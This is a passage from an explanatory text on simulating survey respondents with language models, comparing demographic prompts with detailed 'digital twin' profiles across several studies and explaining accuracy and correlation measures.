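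The app replaced its advertisement every minute, so 25 advertisements amount to less than half an hour of use. If all users clicked at the average rate of 1.8%, about 64% of them would not have clicked on anything in that time. A person's record can therefore become useful before it contains any clicks, because it also shows which advertisements they ignored. Supermarkets collect evidence much more slowly. The Pittsfield households bought mayonnaise about once every four months, so a shop may have to rely on a new customer's demographics or purchases of other things for a year or more when predicting demand for a product like that.

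## Simulating people with language models from demographic or detailed profiles

The targeting models in the last section all had to learn from other customers' choices before they could predict anyone's. A language model, a program trained on a large collection of writing to continue text, can skip that step because the writing already contains much information about how different kinds of people think and act. Researchers and companies therefore increasingly use language models in place of survey respondents.

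The researcher gives a language model a description of a person and a question with its possible answers, and instructs it to reply as that person would. In **demographic simulation**, the description consists only of attributes such as age, gender, race and political orientation. A detailed description might instead contain the transcript of an interview with the person or their answers to hundreds of other questions. Researchers often call a simulation based on such details a "digital twin".

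A language model prompted with demographic attributes is a category model, since two people with the same attributes get the same prompt and any difference between their simulated answers is random. Replacing the attributes with a person's own answers makes it an individual-level model. A researcher can therefore compare the two approaches by changing only the description and keeping the language model, questions and people the same. This comparison is harder with conventional models, which must be refitted for each set of inputs and need far more data for 500 inputs than for five.

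The comparison can still mislead if the description contains the answer to the question, or something very close to it, because the prediction is then too easy. It can also mislead if the model uses the description poorly, as with the Shenzhen residents, where someone else's demographic attributes reduced a language model's accuracy but not a conventional model's. A small gap in accuracy between two descriptions therefore doesn't prove that the extra information is worthless.

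### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues, whose results appear in the first section, collected unusually detailed descriptions of people. They recruited 1,052 American adults with quotas on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed the script of an existing interview study, the American Voices Project. The script begins with the person's life story and then covers subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

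The first version of the study, in 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. The figures below come from the November 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. To keep the answers out of the descriptions, Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. When a description included survey answers, they also removed the ones the model had to predict.

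| What the prediction uses | Accuracy on survey questions |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

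The interview and the survey answers predicted answers equally well overall. The interview was better for questions about background, work and religion, and the survey answers were better for attitudes, so combining them added about three points.

Much of the interview's value seems to come from facts that help predict an answer without stating it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. By one count, the transcripts stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The participant's way of speaking mattered little, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews still gave 68.7% accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, about 24 minutes of conversation, therefore gave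 roughly three quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics.

Park and colleagues tested whether demographics did badly only because the language model has wrong ideas about what people of a given age or race think. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on other participants' descriptions and their answers to the same questions it would have to predict. With demographic descriptions, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, less than three points above always guessing the most common answer. With interviews and survey answers, it reached 75.2%. Demographics alone helped little even after the model had seen how about 840 other participants answered each question, which suggests that the attributes themselves contain little information about these answers.

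The results for the games were different. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. The other games tested trust and cooperation. Park and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the typical error.

| Prediction of choices in the games | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
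| The average choice, for everybody | 0.28 |
| Demographic attributes | 0.27 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

Detailed descriptions did not help, although the participants were consistent enough to leave some room for better predictions. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24 with detailed descriptions and 0.25 with demographics, but the models achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

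Several of the researchers have since founded companies that sell simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding them, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

Other researchers have found much smaller benefits from detailed descriptions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. These included 14 demographic questions, 279 on personality, and tests of reasoning, financial knowledge and attitudes to risk. Given most of these answers, a language model predicted the same people's responses to classic psychology experiments and a pricing survey with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people's own repeated answers. But without a demographics-only comparison, it was unclear how much the detailed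 answers had contributed.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 of them took part in at least one study. The researchers then put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with different descriptions of each person. Like Toubia and colleagues, they measured accuracy by distance on the answer scale:

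accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − simulated answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a range of 6, a simulated answer of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between real and simulated answers across people.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions, demographics included | 0.748 | 0.197 |
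| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the detailed and the demographic descriptions is small enough to be chance. The correlation did improve, but from a very low level. Squaring the figures gives about 2% of the variance for demographics and 4% for the full record. (The correlation is above zero even when the prompt contains nothing about the person, because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

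### Correlation across questions and across people

Random answers score 0.629 on this measure. To see what a distance score rewards, suppose three people rate four statements from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the average answer to each statement for all three.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Prediction for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy spending time with friends | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
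| I like trying new food | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| I would pay more for a famous brand | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| I enjoy filling in forms | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 4 of the 12 predictions match exactly. But the typical miss is two thirds of a point, so accuracy by distance is 0.89.

Correlation can be calculated across questions or across people, with very different results. Across the four questions, Ann's answers (7, 4, 3, 1) have a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions (6, 5, 3, 2). The correlation is 0.90 for Ben and 0.86 for Cara. These high values show only that most people prefer friends to forms. On each question, the model predicts the same number for all three people, so it can't separate those who enjoy company most from those who enjoy it least. Researchers count the correlation across people as zero in such cases.

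A model can also rank people perfectly and still be less accurate than one that predicts the same answer for everyone. If the model had predicted 6, 5 and 4 for Ann, Ben and Cara on the first statement, the correlation across people would have been 1. But every prediction would have been a point too low, so accuracy by distance would have been 0.83, compared with 0.89 for predicting 6 for all three. Similarly, in one of Peng and colleagues' studies, on how much people felt they lacked control, detailed descriptions raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

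Someone choosing whom to send an offer needs the correlation across people. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each participant, which is one reason it was much higher. This probably also explains why personality scores simulated from demographics correlated well with the real ones but were no closer to them than the sample average was (see the first section). Most people's personality scores follow a similar pattern. In Twin-2K-500, for instance, participants averaged 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A simulation that gives everyone roughly this pattern will correlate well with most people's scores. Interviews and survey answers raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.86 and cut the typical error from 0.65 to 0.47 points. The smaller error is the clearer sign that this individual data captured something specific to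 each person.

### Why detailed profiles helped in one study and hardly at all in the other

The amount of data collected from each person is unlikely to explain the difference, because it was similar in the two projects. The measure of accuracy explains part of it. Most of Park and colleagues' survey questions offer a few answers, and a prediction is either right or wrong. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for close predictions, which narrows the gap in scores between a good prediction and a safe guess in the middle of the scale.

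But detailed descriptions can help even when near misses earn partial credit. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, simulated 500 members of a long-running German household panel with three open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They gave partial credit on all but purely categorical questions. Adding 728 other answers to 38 basic facts about each person raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average, and the correlation across people by 0.22. The best version reached a correlation of 0.59, three times Peng and colleagues' figure.

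The kind of answer the models had to predict probably matters more. About two thirds of Kinzinger and Hartmann's 183 test questions concerned migration, housing, employment or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts of this kind are related, so someone's answers about a job narrow down the answers about income. Similarly, many General Social Survey questions concern long-held opinions, which are closely related to a person's other answers in the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to material that the participants had never seen, and described the participants largely through general personality and reasoning tests. As with the shopper whose habits had changed, a longer record helps little if the old answers and the new ones are only weakly related.

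Peng and colleagues tested whether the weak predictions were due to the language model or the records. For the outcomes with enough participants, they trained a conventional decision-tree model on the same records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers across people stayed below 0.29, which means it explained less than a tenth of the variance. The records therefore can't have contained much relevant information, at least in a form that either method could find. The language model did fairly well by comparison. Without seeing any answers to the new questions, it matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people.

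Differences between the language models explain only part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than all three and might predict somewhat better from the same records. But Opus 5.5 with detailed descriptions did not improve predictions of the economic games, which is consistent with the descriptions lacking the relevant information.

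### How simulated people differ from real ones

A simulation that is wrong about individuals can still be useful if its errors cancel out, but simulations based on demographic profiles make errors that don't. Park and colleagues measured several of these errors, which earlier researchers had reported.

| Measure | Real participants | Demographic simulation | Simulation from interview and survey |
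|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Typical gap between simulated and real average, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation between answers to two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real participants | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

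Simulated people vary less than real people. This is partly to be expected, since a sensible forecast gives the same prediction to people with the same known characteristics. Without individual records, a shop can do no better than predict 0.60 for every customer in group A. But it is a mistake to treat such predictions as a sample of people and conclude that the population mostly agrees.

The differences that remain between simulated people follow their group too closely. Judging by the correlations, ideology accounts for roughly a third of the variance in simulated attitudes, compared with about 7% in real ones. Real conservatives and liberals hold many opinions that don't fit the stereotype, and demographic simulation leaves out most of them. In a separate test with 200 participants, simulations based on demographics matched the actual person's answer 61% of the time and the model's default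 answer, given with no description of the person, 75% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the person's answer 73% of the time and the default answer 64% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found that even when a model was given 500 of a person's answers, its simulated answers were closer to those it gave from demographics alone than to the person's real ones. The average differences were 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers read this as evidence that the model relies on stereotypes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a good forecaster with little relevant information should also stay near the group average, while real answers vary widely around it. The same effect could partly explain why simulated answers varied less than real ones in 154 of 164 outcomes.

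Demographic simulation **exaggerated experimental effects** by a factor of 8.2 in the typical experiment, which is harder to excuse. Researchers usually report an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If simulated answers have only 0.70 of the real spread, a perfectly predicted difference will look 1.4 times as large as it is. That is far less than 8.2, so the simulation must also have exaggerated the differences themselves, unless answers varied far less in the experiments than in the survey. In one experiment, real participants showed almost no effect, but the demographic simulation produced a clear and statistically significant one.

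Overestimated effects matter to anyone who uses simulations to plan a study, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. The detailed simulations produced effects 4.9 times too large, so a study based on them would need about 24 times as many participants as planned. The simulations did rank the five experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92 for the detailed ones, although five experiments is a very small sample.

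Simulated people are also too knowledgeable and too sensible, and Park and colleagues' detailed descriptions did not change this in the economic games. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the simulated people correctly answered 54. In a hypothetical choice, about 45% of real participants refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of simulated people refused it. When Peng and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on default options, the simulated people showed the expected human bias, but they didn't in a new experiment on the same bias. The model had probably learned the classic result from its training text, so success with famous experiments is poor evidence that a simulation will work with new ones.

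Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues' simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographics and 5.2 points with detailed descriptions. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered the same questions twice.

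Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated 500 members of a Dutch panel, then clustered the real and simulated respondents separately by their answers. They scored the agreement between the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. In the larger of their two tests, 11 of 12 combinations of model and description scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. The simulations reproduced the overall distribution of answers to each question much better than a model without descriptions did, but a market researcher who used them to look for customer segments would have found groups almost unrelated to the real ones.

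### When extra attributes help and when they hurt

Information about a person helps most when their answer differs from the usual one, so one clue to whether a detailed description will help is how much people disagree about the question. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their test questions by how well one of the models did without any description. All the extra answers added only 2.2 points of accuracy on the easiest third, where accuracy with basic facts was already about 90%, and 8.6 points on the hardest third.

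Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in four American and German surveys. From each survey, they took ten questions on which respondents nearly all agreed and ten on which they were most divided. Without any description of the respondents, the simulated distribution of answers was closer to the real one on the questions with near-agreement, but with five attributes per person, it was closer on the divisive ones.

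This is compatible with the finding by Jia and colleagues that their simulations were most accurate on questions where people agreed, because the two studies measured different things. Jia and colleagues counted exact matches for individuals, and on such questions the usual answer is right for nearly everyone. Fröhling and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, and descriptions consistently brought the simulated distributions closer to the real ones. A model without a description tends to give everyone the usual answer, which comes close to the real distribution only when people agree. A researcher can therefore expect the highest accuracy on uncontroversial questions but the largest benefit from descriptions on divisive ones.

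More information about a person helps less than one might hope. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, the first 182 extra answers didn't improve accuracy, and most of the gain came from the next 364. In Jia and colleagues' study, which predicted later answers on different topics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no description, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the most similar ones. Years of survey answers therefore improved accuracy slightly less than the background facts had.

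Language models are not good at choosing which attributes to include in a profile. Fröhling and colleagues chose five attributes for each question, either by their correlation with the answers in existing survey data or by asking the model which would be most useful. The attributes chosen from the data gave better results, and the models often picked different attributes when asked again. Fröhling and colleagues cite research by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, reduced accuracy on some tasks by up to 30 points. They also cite Hwang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a person's three past opinions closest to the question worked about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together.

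It also helps to give the model a person's original answers rather than a summary. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that all three models were less accurate with written summaries than with the original questions and answers, though the difference was very small for one of them. In one summary, a woman's choice of the lowest of six points on a question about getting annoyed became a statement that she doesn't get annoyed.

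The strongest claim that extra detail reduces accuracy comes from marketing. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) asked simulated audiences to predict whether companies' social media posts and marketing emails would get a high or low response, and averaged their predictions. Audiences described only by age and gender were right 61.8% of the time on average. Audiences built from "ideal customer profiles", which add interests, motives and habits, were right 52.7% of the time when a language model had written the profiles and 50.7% when experts had defined them. The researchers also found that the model's internal representations of different people became more alike as they added attributes.

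They also tested whether the groups that disagree most in real life are the ones a model separates most, and the correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. They tested only pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, so the correlations would probably have been low even for a fairly good model.

An ideal customer profile describes an imaginary customer, so it is a long description of a category and contains nothing that a real person has said or done. The marketing result is therefore evidence about how much detail to use when describing a segment, but it doesn't show whether real customers' records would have predicted the response better. The target was also the response of a whole audience, and individual records help less in predicting that.
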